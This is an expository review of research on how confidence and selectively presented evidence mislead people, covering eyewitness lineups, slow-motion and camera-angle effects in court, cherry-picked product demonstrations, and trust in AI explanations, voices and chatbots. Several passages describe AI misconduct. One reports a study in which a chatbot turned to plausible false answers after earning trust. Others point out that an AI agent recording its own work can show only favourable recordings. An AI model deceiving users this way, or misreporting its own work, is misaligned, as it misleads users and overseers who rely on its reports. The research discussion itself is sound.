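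In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) showed 1,565 adults a video of four football fans attacking a rival fan, followed by four lineups, two of which contained a culprit. After each choice, participants read a randomly assigned message, either that they had done very well and agreed with most people or that most people had answered differently. They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%, and ratings above 70% count as high in the table.

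| Feedback | Correct picks of a culprit made with high confidence | Picks of an innocent suspect made with high confidence | High-confidence picks of a suspect that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 242 of 618 (39%) | 35 of 197 (18%) | 87% |
| Encouraging | 375 of 623 (60%) | 109 of 220 (50%) | 77% |

The feedback came after the choice, so it could not change anyone's accuracy. In signal detection terms, it moved the cut-off for high confidence without changing discrimination. Encouraged witnesses were about one and a half times as likely as discouraged ones to be highly confident when they were right, and almost three times as likely when they were wrong. Encouragement therefore made high confidence weaker evidence of accuracy. Among highly confident witnesses, correct picks outnumbered mistaken ones by about 7 to 1 after discouraging feedback and by about 3.4 to 1 after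 encouraging feedback.

Witnesses who recognise the culprit can rely on that memory when they rate their confidence. Those who guess have little to base a rating on, so another person's reaction can sway them more. Bell and colleagues used a statistical model to separate guesses from recognition, and the results supported this explanation. But every witness received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from praise and how much from discouragement.

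### Whether jurors rely on confidence

Inflated confidence does the most harm if jurors believe it. Based on earlier experiments, including one by Brewer and Burke in 2002, Price and colleagues expected jurors to trust a more confident witness more. In their videos, the witness reported being either 70% or 90% sure. Average guilt ratings were about 56 and 60, respectively, and confidence had no significant effect on ratings or verdicts. Lighting made a larger difference, with average ratings of about 62 when the witness had seen the robber under a streetlight and 54 when it had been dark.

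This is weak evidence that jurors ignore confidence. The witness said "pretty sure" in both versions, so the two may have sounded similar. When Price and colleagues asked students about their concerns, 29% mentioned the witness's confidence. Witnesses at real trials often sound far more certain than this witness did in either version.

*Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) describes how confident witnesses were in cases where DNA tests later cleared the person convicted. Nearly all the witnesses who identified these defendants were highly confident at trial, but in 34 of the 161 cases with trial records, witnesses testified that they had initially been uncertain.

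### When a confident witness is probably right

Many courts responded to such cases by treating confidence as almost worthless. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that this went too far. They concluded that an adult who confidently identifies a suspect is very likely to be right if the police have tested the witness's memory properly. Researchers call the necessary conditions "pristine":

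- The lineup has only one suspect, who does not stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is, and so cannot give hints. (This is called blind administration.)
- The witness says how confident they are immediately, before anyone reacts to their choice.
- This is the first test of the witness's memory of the suspect, and nothing has contaminated that memory beforehand.

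According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Wixted and Wells think that ignoring confidence altogether can also contribute to wrongful convictions. A court that ignores confidence will miss the warning that a witness who hesitated at the first identification may be mistaken.

The experiment by Ayala and colleagues met most of these conditions. The table uses the results for lineups that showed all six faces at once. The last two columns come from applying Bayes' theorem to the counts, assuming first that half of all suspects are guilty and then that 35% are.

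| Confidence | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked (estimate) | Correct if 50% are guilty | Correct if 35% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 262 | 65 | 80% | 68% |
| 70 to 80 | 219 | 20 | 92% | 85% |
| 90 to 100 | 414 | 9 | 98% | 96% |

If the suspects police put in lineups are often innocent, hesitant identifications become much less reliable, but confident ones remain almost as reliable. Confidence is far more useful here than in lie detection because witnesses distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones much better than people distinguish lies from truths. Wixted and Mickes put d', a measure of this ability, at 1.96 for these lineups, compared with 0.24 for the average lie-detection experiment.

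The 35% comes from a study of 348 police lineups in Houston, Texas. Nobody knows which of those suspects were guilty, so Wixted and his co-workers fitted a signal detection model to how often witnesses picked suspects, fillers or nobody at each level of confidence. They estimated that about 97% of confident identifications would be correct if half the suspects were guilty, which is close to the laboratory result.

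Wixted and Mickes checked the method by applying the model to the laboratory lineups without specifying which ones had contained the culprit. The model estimated that 45% contained the culprit when the true share was 50%, and 60% when the true share was 61%. This makes the Houston figures more credible, but they still depend on the model's assumptions about how real witnesses decide.

### What happens after a poor view

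The main scientific dispute is about witnesses who barely saw the culprit. In the laboratory experiment, a third of witnesses confidently identified a suspect after seeing the crime from a simulated distance of 10 feet. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and 89% of those identifications were correct. Wixted and Mickes think witnesses realise their view was poor and require a stronger feeling of recognition before they say they are sure.

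This adjustment can fail. In an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, at a distance of 20 metres, only 63% of confident identifications of a suspect were correct. Wixted and Mickes note that this figure comes from 19 identifications among 1,194 witnesses, so a few careless participants could have distorted it. The 89% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 33 identifications.

Critics also question whether accuracy should cover only picks of suspects. At 210 feet, almost half of all confident picks were of fillers. Wixted and Mickes reply that courts need to know whether an identified suspect is guilty, and that nobody prosecutes a filler. They are right about what courts need, but the high accuracy for suspects depends on the lineup as well as the witness. Witnesses are wrong more often than that accuracy suggests, and most of their mistaken picks are of fillers, who are known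 to be innocent. A confident identification deserves less trust when the witness saw only one person or a badly chosen group.

*Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence after a more realistic crime. The 842 children and 213 adults wore virtual reality headsets that let them look all around a park while two men approached a woman and stole her bags. The thieves were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. The lineups met the pristine conditions, but discrimination was poor in every group, with a d' between 0.14 and 0.66.

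When children were highly confident, only about 56% of their identifications of a suspect were correct. The figure was about 70% for those aged 9 to 13 and close to chance for younger ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that the claim about pristine conditions failed for both children and adults. The evidence for this is fairly strong for children, but so few adults were highly confident that the researchers couldn't calculate how accurate they were. Wixted and Mickes would expect high confidence to be rare among adults who know that their memory is poor.

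### How far the two sides still disagree

Berkowitz and colleagues accept that initial confidence can be useful and that an unsure first identification is a serious warning. They object to treating high confidence as more important than everything else in a case, and they quote Wixted's testimony at a 2019 trial as an example.

They also object to claims that nearly all the witnesses in the DNA cases were unsure at first. Only 4 of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure. The rest of the evidence came from what witnesses remembered at trial, and often nobody had asked them about their initial confidence. So nobody knows how many of these witnesses were confident and wrong from the start.

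Berkowitz and colleagues' most important practical objection is that a witness's memory can be damaged before the police hold a lineup. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and then sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for another assault. The clerk decides that this man is the attacker and later picks him confidently from a lineup. Even a perfectly fair lineup would only test whether the clerk remembers the photograph. They also cite evidence that people who are bad at recognising faces were only about 60% accurate when they were 100% confident.

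The two sides have since moved closer. Wixted and Mickes now reject the idea that "confidence trumps all", and agree that a publicised photograph can make even a confident identification unreliable. In *Eyewitness suspect identification*, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues (2025) set out six claims that they say reflect an emerging consensus, though they do not regard every claim as firmly established. They agree that the value of confidence depends on how the police chose the suspect, how and when they tested the witness, and when the witness stated their confidence. They also think a witness's response can be strong evidence of innocence under some conditions. The group includes Fitzgerald, who had questioned whether the Houston lineups were fair, but not Berkowitz or her co-authors.

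The two sides still disagree, mostly about how often real cases meet the conditions and how bad a view must be before confidence stops being informative. Neither side thinks jurors should rely on how sure a witness sounds in court, months after the lineup and perhaps after encouragement from the police. A statement of confidence from the first fair test, made before any feedback, is much better evidence. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend filming every lineup, whether live, video or photo, so that jurors can see how confident the witness was at the time and check whether anyone gave hints. An overseer's confidence in an AI agent's work could also be recorded early, before any feedback.

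## Recordings and demonstrations chosen by an interested party

A film of a lineup lets jurors check whether the police gave hints, but whoever places the camera and decides which part the jurors will watch may want a particular verdict. A lawyer who replays a security video and a manufacturer that films its own product also choose what viewers see and have a stake in what they conclude. Even a genuine recording can mislead viewers about what happened or how often it happens.

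### Slow motion and judgments of intent

A jury convicted John Lewis of fatally shooting a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), Lewis's lawyer argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look intentional. The court rejected the argument.

*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the actions were more intentional than people who watched at normal speed did. They also felt that the person had more time to act. For the murder footage, viewers rated how much time the shooter had to assess the situation before firing, from 0 (almost none)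 to 100 (quite a lot). The average was 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

Telling viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, showing the action at both speeds did the same.

Caruso and his colleagues then simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people. At normal speed, 39 juries would have begun deliberations unanimously ready to convict, compared with 150 in slow motion. If jurors make up their minds independently, slow motion has to change the mind of only about one viewer in eleven to produce this fourfold increase. When a share q of viewers would convict, the chance that all 12 jurors would convict is q¹², so 39 in 1,000 corresponds to a q of about 76%, and 150 in 1,000 to about 85%.

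Nobody knows for certain what the gunman intended, so these experiments can't show which speed led people closer to the truth. Studies of football referees can measure accuracy roughly, because a panel of senior referees can agree on the right decision for each foul. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 88 elite referees 60 tackles from real matches, half at normal speed and half four times slower. The referees agreed with the panel on 63% of the slow clips and 61% of the others, which was not a significant difference. But they gave harsher penalties in slow motion, which multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5 in the study's statistical model. In signal detection terms, the referees' leaning changed, with no clear change in their discrimination.

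In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) did not find that slow motion makes incidents look more deliberate. They tested 80 of the 100 officials who run matches in England's top two divisions. The officials judged 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a small, non-significant difference. Slow motion made them more lenient about incidents that had earned a yellow card on the pitch and stricter about those that had earned a red. Mather and Breivik think it may therefore help officials separate moderate offences from serious ones. If so, their decisions should have matched a senior panel's more often in slow motion, but agreement was 55.4% in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed.

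One possible reason for the conflict is how long people watched. Spitz and colleagues' slow clips lasted about 12 seconds and their normal ones about 3, so referees had about four times as long to look at each slow tackle. Mather and Breivik cut every clip to 6 seconds and showed each incident twice.

The most recent evidence supports the original finding. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (2026) reports four experiments with about 80 to 100 people each. Most of the experiments used animated stick figures. In three of the four, including one with real sports videos, viewers saw more intent the slower the clip was. The effect is probably real for general audiences, but the evidence on elite officials remains mixed.

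Slow motion can still work better for some questions. Spitz and colleagues cite research in which assistant referees judged offside more accurately at slower speeds, since offside depends on where players are at one moment. Football's rule-makers recommend slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for the intensity of a foul. A lawyer replaying a shooting has no such guidance and can pick whichever speed suits the client.

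### Where the camera points

Police in many countries film interrogations, partly so that courts can see whether a suspect confessed freely. They usually point the camera at the suspect, whom jurors want to see, but this leaves the interrogator mostly out of view.

Lassiter, Beers and colleagues (2002), in *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, describe the first test of whether camera angle affects how coercive an interrogation seems. In 1986, Daniel Lassiter and Audrey Irvine used three cameras to film one mock interrogation, in which a woman first denied stealing clothing and then confessed. Students thought the police had used the least coercion when the film focused on her, more when it showed her and the detective equally well, and the most when it mainly showed the detective. Only 24 students took part, eight for each camera, but later experiments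 repeated the result with other crimes and many more people.

The likely cause is illusory causation, the tendency to give too much responsibility for an event to whoever is easiest to see. In a 1975 experiment by Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske, observers sat in different places around two people having a conversation. The observers thought the speaker they were facing had influenced the conversation more.

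In *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2005) used a more realistic confession, re-enacting part of the interrogation of Bradley Page. Page was a student convicted, largely on the basis of a confession he withdrew, of killing his girlfriend. His interrogators had falsely told him that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon, then suggested that he close his eyes and imagine how he might have killed her. Many experts regard the confession as coerced. Ninety-one students watched the 30-minute film from one of two camera angles.

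| Camera angle | Judged the confession voluntary | Judged the suspect guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on the suspect | 64% | 96% |
| Suspect and detective equally visible | 45% | 83% |

The camera angle had no significant effect on confidence, which averaged 7.3 out of 9 for verdicts and 6.3 for judgments of voluntariness. Students in the 1986 experiment were also confident whichever film they saw. Evidently, viewers did not feel less sure when the camera hid half of the conversation.

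A better camera angle does not solve every problem with confessions. Courts tell jurors to disregard a confession they find involuntary, and these students had little other evidence. Yet when they could see both people equally well, 55% called the confession involuntary and 83% voted guilty, so at least 38% did both.

Lassiter and his co-workers tried many ways to remove the bias. Viewers remained biased when they discussed the case in groups, and when the researchers warned them about the effect of camera angle or told them to concentrate on what the suspect said. Making viewers feel accountable for their decisions did not help either, nor did detailed instructions from a judge in a simulated trial. People who enjoy careful thinking were just as susceptible as everyone else.

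Showing the suspect and the interrogator equally worked better. These films led to about the same judgments as sound recordings and transcripts, while films that focused on the suspect made confessions seem more voluntary. The problem is therefore the camera angle rather than video itself. Most of this research comes from one laboratory and uses mock interrogations, but the case for moving the camera is strong because the effect is large and many other remedies have failed.

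*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (2019) found that people saw less intent in a police officer's actions when they watched footage from the officer's body camera than from a car's dashboard camera. A body camera shows little of the person wearing it. If people hold someone more responsible when that person is easy to see, a police force could make its officers look less blameworthy by releasing genuine body camera footage and withholding the dashboard footage.

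### Animations in court

The maker of an animation has even more freedom, because they decide how every object moves. In 1997, Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn tested how this affects mock jurors. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the case concerned a man who had either fallen or jumped from the roof of a building. The physical evidence was the distance between the body and the wall, with 5 to 10 feet suggesting a fall and 20 to 25 feet suggesting a jump.

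Some mock jurors only heard testimony about how far away a man had landed, while others also watched an animation. When the animation was neutral and showed the man landing where his body was found, jurors' judgments agreed with the physical evidence more often than those of jurors who only heard testimony. When each side used an animation of its own theory, jurors more often reached conclusions that contradicted the physical evidence. Some accepted that a man who simply fell could land 20 to 25 feet away. *Animating justice?*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, describes the effects as both "facilitative and prejudicial".

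A later experiment with 238 students suggests that an animation can make testimony more persuasive whether or not the other evidence supports it. The students read a transcript of a fictional trial and heard the defendant's testimony either alone, with a still picture, or with an animation. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation, averaged over versions where the testimony fit the other evidence and versions where it did not.

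Neither result shows whether animations make jurors more confident. The psychologist Neal Roese and his colleagues studied this with animated reconstructions of accidents, and the Illinois News Bureau reports that watching one raised people's confidence, though not necessarily their accuracy. The researchers focused on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. The animations also made people more punitive, although lawyers often assume that animations make the facts clearer and the verdict fairer.

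### The best of ten attempts

Someone who wants to impress an audience can make several recordings and show the best one, without having to slow it down or draw an animation.

Suppose a company wants to buy a robot that picks up awkward parcels. A good robot succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, and the buyer thinks the robot on offer is equally likely to be either. The manufacturer sends a film of one successful attempt. If it filmed only one attempt and would have sent the film whatever happened, the film would be three times as likely to show a success with a good robot as with a poor one. This likelihood ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, so the buyer should be 75% confident that the robot is good.

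Now suppose the manufacturer films n attempts and sends a success if it gets one. A robot that succeeds with probability p fails every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the attempts are independent. So

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts filmed | Good robot succeeds at least once | Poor robot succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the robot is good |
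|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.94 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 83.2% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97.2% | 1.03 | 51% |

If a manufacturer can film ten attempts and show only the best, almost any robot will produce a good film, so the film is almost no evidence of the robot's quality. A buyer who thinks it was the only attempt will be 75% confident when only 51% is justified. Watching the film more closely won't help, because it doesn't show the other nine attempts. The same calculation applies to anyone who chooses which recording to show, including an AI agent that records its own work.

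A full record of the ten attempts would be far more useful than the film. A poor robot fails 70% of the time and a good one 10%, so each success multiplies the odds that the robot is good by 3, and each failure divides them by 7. Seven successes and three failures give a likelihood ratio of 3⁷/7³, or about 6.4, which justifies 86% confidence. Six successes and four failures give a ratio of about 0.3, which justifies only 23%. The manufacturer could choose the same impressive film from either set of attempts.

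Buyers usually don't know how many attempts there were. If a buyer thinks the maker was equally likely to film one attempt or pick the best of ten, whatever the robot's quality, a successful film justifies about 60% confidence that the robot is good. But makers of poor robots have more reason to keep filming. If makers of good robots film once and send the result, while makers of poor ones pick the best of ten, 90% of the good robots and 97% of the poor ones will come with a successful film. Seeing a success should then lower the buyer's confidence slightly, to 48%.

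Selected films can still be strong evidence that something is possible. Suppose the parcel is so difficult that a good robot lifts it half the time and a poor one only 1% of the time. Even with ten attempts, a poor robot has less than a 10% chance of producing a successful film, compared with 99.9% for a good one. The likelihood ratio is about 10, and the film justifies 91% confidence that the robot is good. So a buyer can learn more from a selected film if a poor product would almost never manage the task. The film still doesn't show how often a good robot succeeds, which the buyer needs to know before replacing any staff.

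The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. Some robots may always lift certain parcels and always drop others, so repeating an attempt gives the same result. The manufacturer can then choose an easy parcel and film the robot lifting it once. It could truthfully say it had sent the only recording it made, but the buyer would still learn little about how the robot handles other parcels.

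### Why silence should count against the presenter

Economists have reason to think that sellers should not be able to fool people for long by choosing what to show. If buyers are suitably suspicious of whatever a seller leaves out, sellers with good results will want to show everything.

Suppose an independent inspector watches each manufacturer's robot make ten attempts and records how many succeed. The manufacturer can publish this score or withhold it, but can't change it. Buyers know the score exists, and they think every result from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If they assume that a silent manufacturer has an average score of 5, every manufacturer that scored 6 or more will publish. Buyers should then realise that silence means a score of 5 or less, and lower their estimate to 2.5. That gives manufacturers with scores of 3, 4 and 5 a reason to publish as well. Silence now means 0, 1 or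 2, with an average of 1, so those that scored 2 publish. The estimate drops to 0.5, and those that scored 1 publish too. In the end, only a manufacturer that scored 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a version of this argument in 1981. It implies that competition can lead sellers to disclose even unfavourable information without a law requiring it. But the information has to be cheap to publish and easy to verify, and buyers have to know that the seller has it. A manufacturer that films its own robot in private can delete the failures and say there was only one attempt. Buyers then can't infer from its silence that it is hiding failures, because they can't tell a manufacturer hiding nine failures from one that filmed only once.

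Buyers also have to carry the reasoning far enough. If they are only suspicious enough to assume that a silent manufacturer scored 4, manufacturers that scored 0, 1, 2 or 3 will do best to say nothing. Those manufacturers average 1.5, so buyers will overrate them by 2.5 successes out of ten on average.

### Audiences that are not sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a similar result from a laboratory test of the theory. One participant, the sender, had private information about quality and could either disclose it truthfully or withhold it. Another, the receiver, had to judge the quality. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their judgments.

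On average, the senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate, and those who expected a more generous response to silence withheld more. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, the 2015 version of the paper, reports that senders disclosed less often than they would have if everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

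In that game, receivers at least knew that a particular sender had chosen to say nothing. People also have trouble when they see some of the evidence and have to allow for the part that is missing. Enke studied this in *What You See Is All There Is*, using experiments modelled on news sources that share information only if it fits what their audience already believes. Many participants treated the average of the information they saw as the average of all the information. Someone who did this with the robot films would see only successes and conclude that the robot never fails.

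In the 2017 version of the paper, Enke reports that some participants corrected fully for the selection, while many others answered exactly as they would have if nothing had been missing. The average response therefore describes few individuals well, and several people who watch a demonstration for a company may disagree sharply about how much it proves.

Enke (2017) reports in *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect* that people who ignored the missing information had made deliberate calculations and were confident in them, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. The complexity of the problem seems to have narrowed their attention to what they could see. Asking such people to take more care might not help much, since their arithmetic was already right for the evidence they had considered.

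## Voice, video and explanations from AI systems

An AI system can write a long justification of every answer, read it aloud or deliver it through a talking face, so the people who judge its output receive evidence through many of the same channels as jurors and interviewers. Experiments on these channels often measure trust and reliance as well as confidence and accuracy. When a patient asks a medical chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together, trust is the patient's attitude to the chatbot, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the patient does, such as taking the drugs without asking a pharmacist. A friendlier voice might raise trust without changing reliance, confidence or accuracy.

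Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK evaluate an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each assessment, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but they struggled to tell the three apart. The researchers tried five ways of introducing the system. Only one, which showed people that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result, reliably affected how well their ratings of single cases matched the system's performance. People did not improve steadily with practice over 15 cases.

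### Longer explanations

Length alone can raise confidence in an AI system's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three large language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) answer multiple-choice and trivia questions. The experiments' 301 participants judged how likely each answer was to be right. Most could not check the answers themselves, and on the multiple-choice questions their own answers were no more accurate than the models'. The models are now old, and they were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, which the researchers had chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty.

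In the experiments on length, 179 participants saw a mix of long explanations, short explanations and bare answers with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The bare answers were about 9 words long, and the long explanations were 64 to 115 words. Participants were least confident after bare answers, more confident after short explanations and most confident after long ones.

Longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.57 for bare answers and 0.54 for long explanations. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this score as if it did.

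These scores can be put on the same scale as the lie-detection results. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves that lie d' apart, the difference between one draw from each has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. So

AUC = Φ(d'/√2),

and the scores of 0.57 and 0.54 correspond to a d' of about 0.25 and 0.14. People judged the models' answers about as badly as they judge whether strangers are lying, where the average d' is 0.24.

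The probabilities the models assigned internally to their own answers were much more informative, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 (a d' of roughly 1), but their default explanations did not convey this information. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the responses in which the wording matched the internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model was unsure. Calibration and discrimination both improved. They selected these responses from existing data and did not run a new experiment, but the result suggests that accurate expressions of doubt help people more than extra reasons do.

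AI can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and co-workers in which people solved logic problems from a law school entrance test. Those helped by a language model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. In another experiment Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and the effect lasted after the system was gone.

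People can sometimes spot bad advice in text. *But it sounded confident*, published in July 2026, reports that participants' trust in a chatbot's medical advice was about two points lower on the study's scale when the advice was inaccurate. Perhaps the chatbot's errors were easier to notice than wrong answers to specialist exam questions.

### Adding a voice or a face

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 American adults to find out whether speech makes the same answers more credible. Each person sent a mock AI system 20 ready-made questions, such as whether it is safe to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. Half only read the answers, while the others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

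People who heard the voice rated the answers as slightly more accurate (odds ratio 1.12) and the system as more human-like. Cohn and colleagues report no effect of the voice on ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness. The wording was identical, so the voice raised the accuracy ratings without making the answers more accurate. But the effect was small, and a higher rating doesn't show that people would miss more errors.

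The evidence on faces is thin, and little of it suggests that people trust an AI system more when it has a face. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated their trust in an AI system that offered emotional support at an average of 7.5 out of 10 when it had only a voice and 7.05 when it appeared as a virtual human. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the ratings, which was at least 1.5.

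*Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* compared four kinds of consultation. Average credibility was about 48 for a human in person, 45 for a human on video, 45 for a simulated AI chatbot and 32 for a simulated AI avatar. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 163 people and widely varying ratings, the experiment could have missed a real drop for the avatar.

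A September 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found that people generally trusted text more than voices or embodied systems, particularly in healthcare. It warns that this finding rests on two papers from one institution that share four authors. Another study in the review found that a physical body raised trust in more casual settings.

Faces and voices may have effects that none of these ratings capture. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* describes a four-week trial in which people with a video chatbot increased their physical activity more than people with a text chatbot (an effect size of 1.14, compared with 0.35). But the margins of error overlap widely, and someone who exercises more has not necessarily become a better judge of the chatbot's advice. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites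 a four-week randomised trial in which voice and text did not differ significantly in their effects on loneliness or on how much people socialised. It treats the effect of adding a face to a voice system as still untested.

### Conversation and persuasion

Interaction seems to matter more for persuasion than sound or pictures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read one political message written by an AI model or discussed the issue with the model in text. Conversation changed their opinions more than the single message did, by 41% with GPT-4o (about 3 percentage points) and 52% with GPT-4.5 (about 3.6 points). This implies a shift of roughly 7 points from the message and 10 from the conversation. A month later, at least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

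A conversation allows quicker exchange than a single message, so it counts as a richer channel even when both are text. It also leaves room for more arguments. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and some of their advantage over single messages could come from the amount of evidence, which is one of the more reliable influences on persuasion.

Video appears to add little to persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that, in text conversations, AI was more persuasive than skilled people who had prepared for the task and had incentives to win. The paper also cites large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Neither experiment on conversation measured whether people ended up closer to the truth.

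### When a reliable assistant starts to deceive

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested how accurately 917 people answered questions about subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. In each of three rounds, participants had three questions and three videos that contained the answers. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask a text chatbot that had access to the videos. For part of this second group, the chatbot was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but false answers in the last one.

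The table shows approximate accuracy for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes. Several figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| Help available | Had watched the relevant part | Had not watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and a helpful chatbot | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and a deceiving chatbot | 81% | 20% |

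People who skipped the relevant footage did far worse with the deceiving chatbot than with no chatbot. Yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. It was slightly lower among people who had not watched the footage, but having an honest or deceiving chatbot made almost no difference to it.

The chatbot communicated only in text, so this is not a case of vivid evidence misleading people. Watching the video, which was the original source, seems to have protected them from a false summary. How strongly it protected them is uncertain, because participants chose whether to watch. Careful people may have watched more and also made fewer mistakes for other reasons. Some people watched because the chatbot's answer looked wrong. For long videos, people asked the chatbot and then checked the footage on 9.9% of questions with the helpful version and 13.8% with the deceiving one.

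The protection also depends on where the footage comes from. These videos existed before anyone asked the chatbot a question, and the chatbot could not change them. When an AI agent records its own work, the footage is not independent of the agent.

### Advice split into its sources

Some designers try to help people judge an AI system by showing how it reached its answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to decide whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the verdicts the model reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group received written explanations.

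| What the AI showed | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy, which Mishra and colleagues call "appropriate reliance" (last column), rose from 61.8% to 66.9% with the richest display, but only because people followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. People caught fewer of its mistakes. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d' from signal detection theory, hardly changed, at about 0.31 with the simplest display and 0.38 with the richest. Anyone who had followed every verdict without looking at the cars would have been right 75% of the time.

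The same behaviour would do harm with a worse adviser. The richest display raised the rate at which people followed correct advice by 9.6 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice by 8.4. If the AI is right with probability p, the change in accuracy is

9.6p − 8.4(1 − p),

which is negative when p is below about 47%. This assumes that people would react to the display in the same way whatever the quality of the advice. An employer who measured only the share of correct decisions would see an improvement with a good system and wouldn't learn that reviewers had become less likely to stop a bad one.

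Agreement between the separate verdicts caused most of the change. When the model's verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing both cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts differed, showing them changed nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often in both cases, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were less independent than they looked.

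### Explanations that people can check

Explanations help more when they point to something people can verify. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an initial answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and suggested carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly suggested nitrogen, with 87% confidence. A player who read the explanations could catch the error by redoing the arithmetic, but one who chose the answer with the higher confidence score would have been wrong.

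Across the tournament, explanations that cited specific clues in the question led players to abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations and superficial similarity to the question, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning. When one of the AI teammates endorsed the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

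The players' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds of this part of the game. Expert players with a stake in the result and many chances to learn about their AI teammates are probably better placed than most chatbot users.

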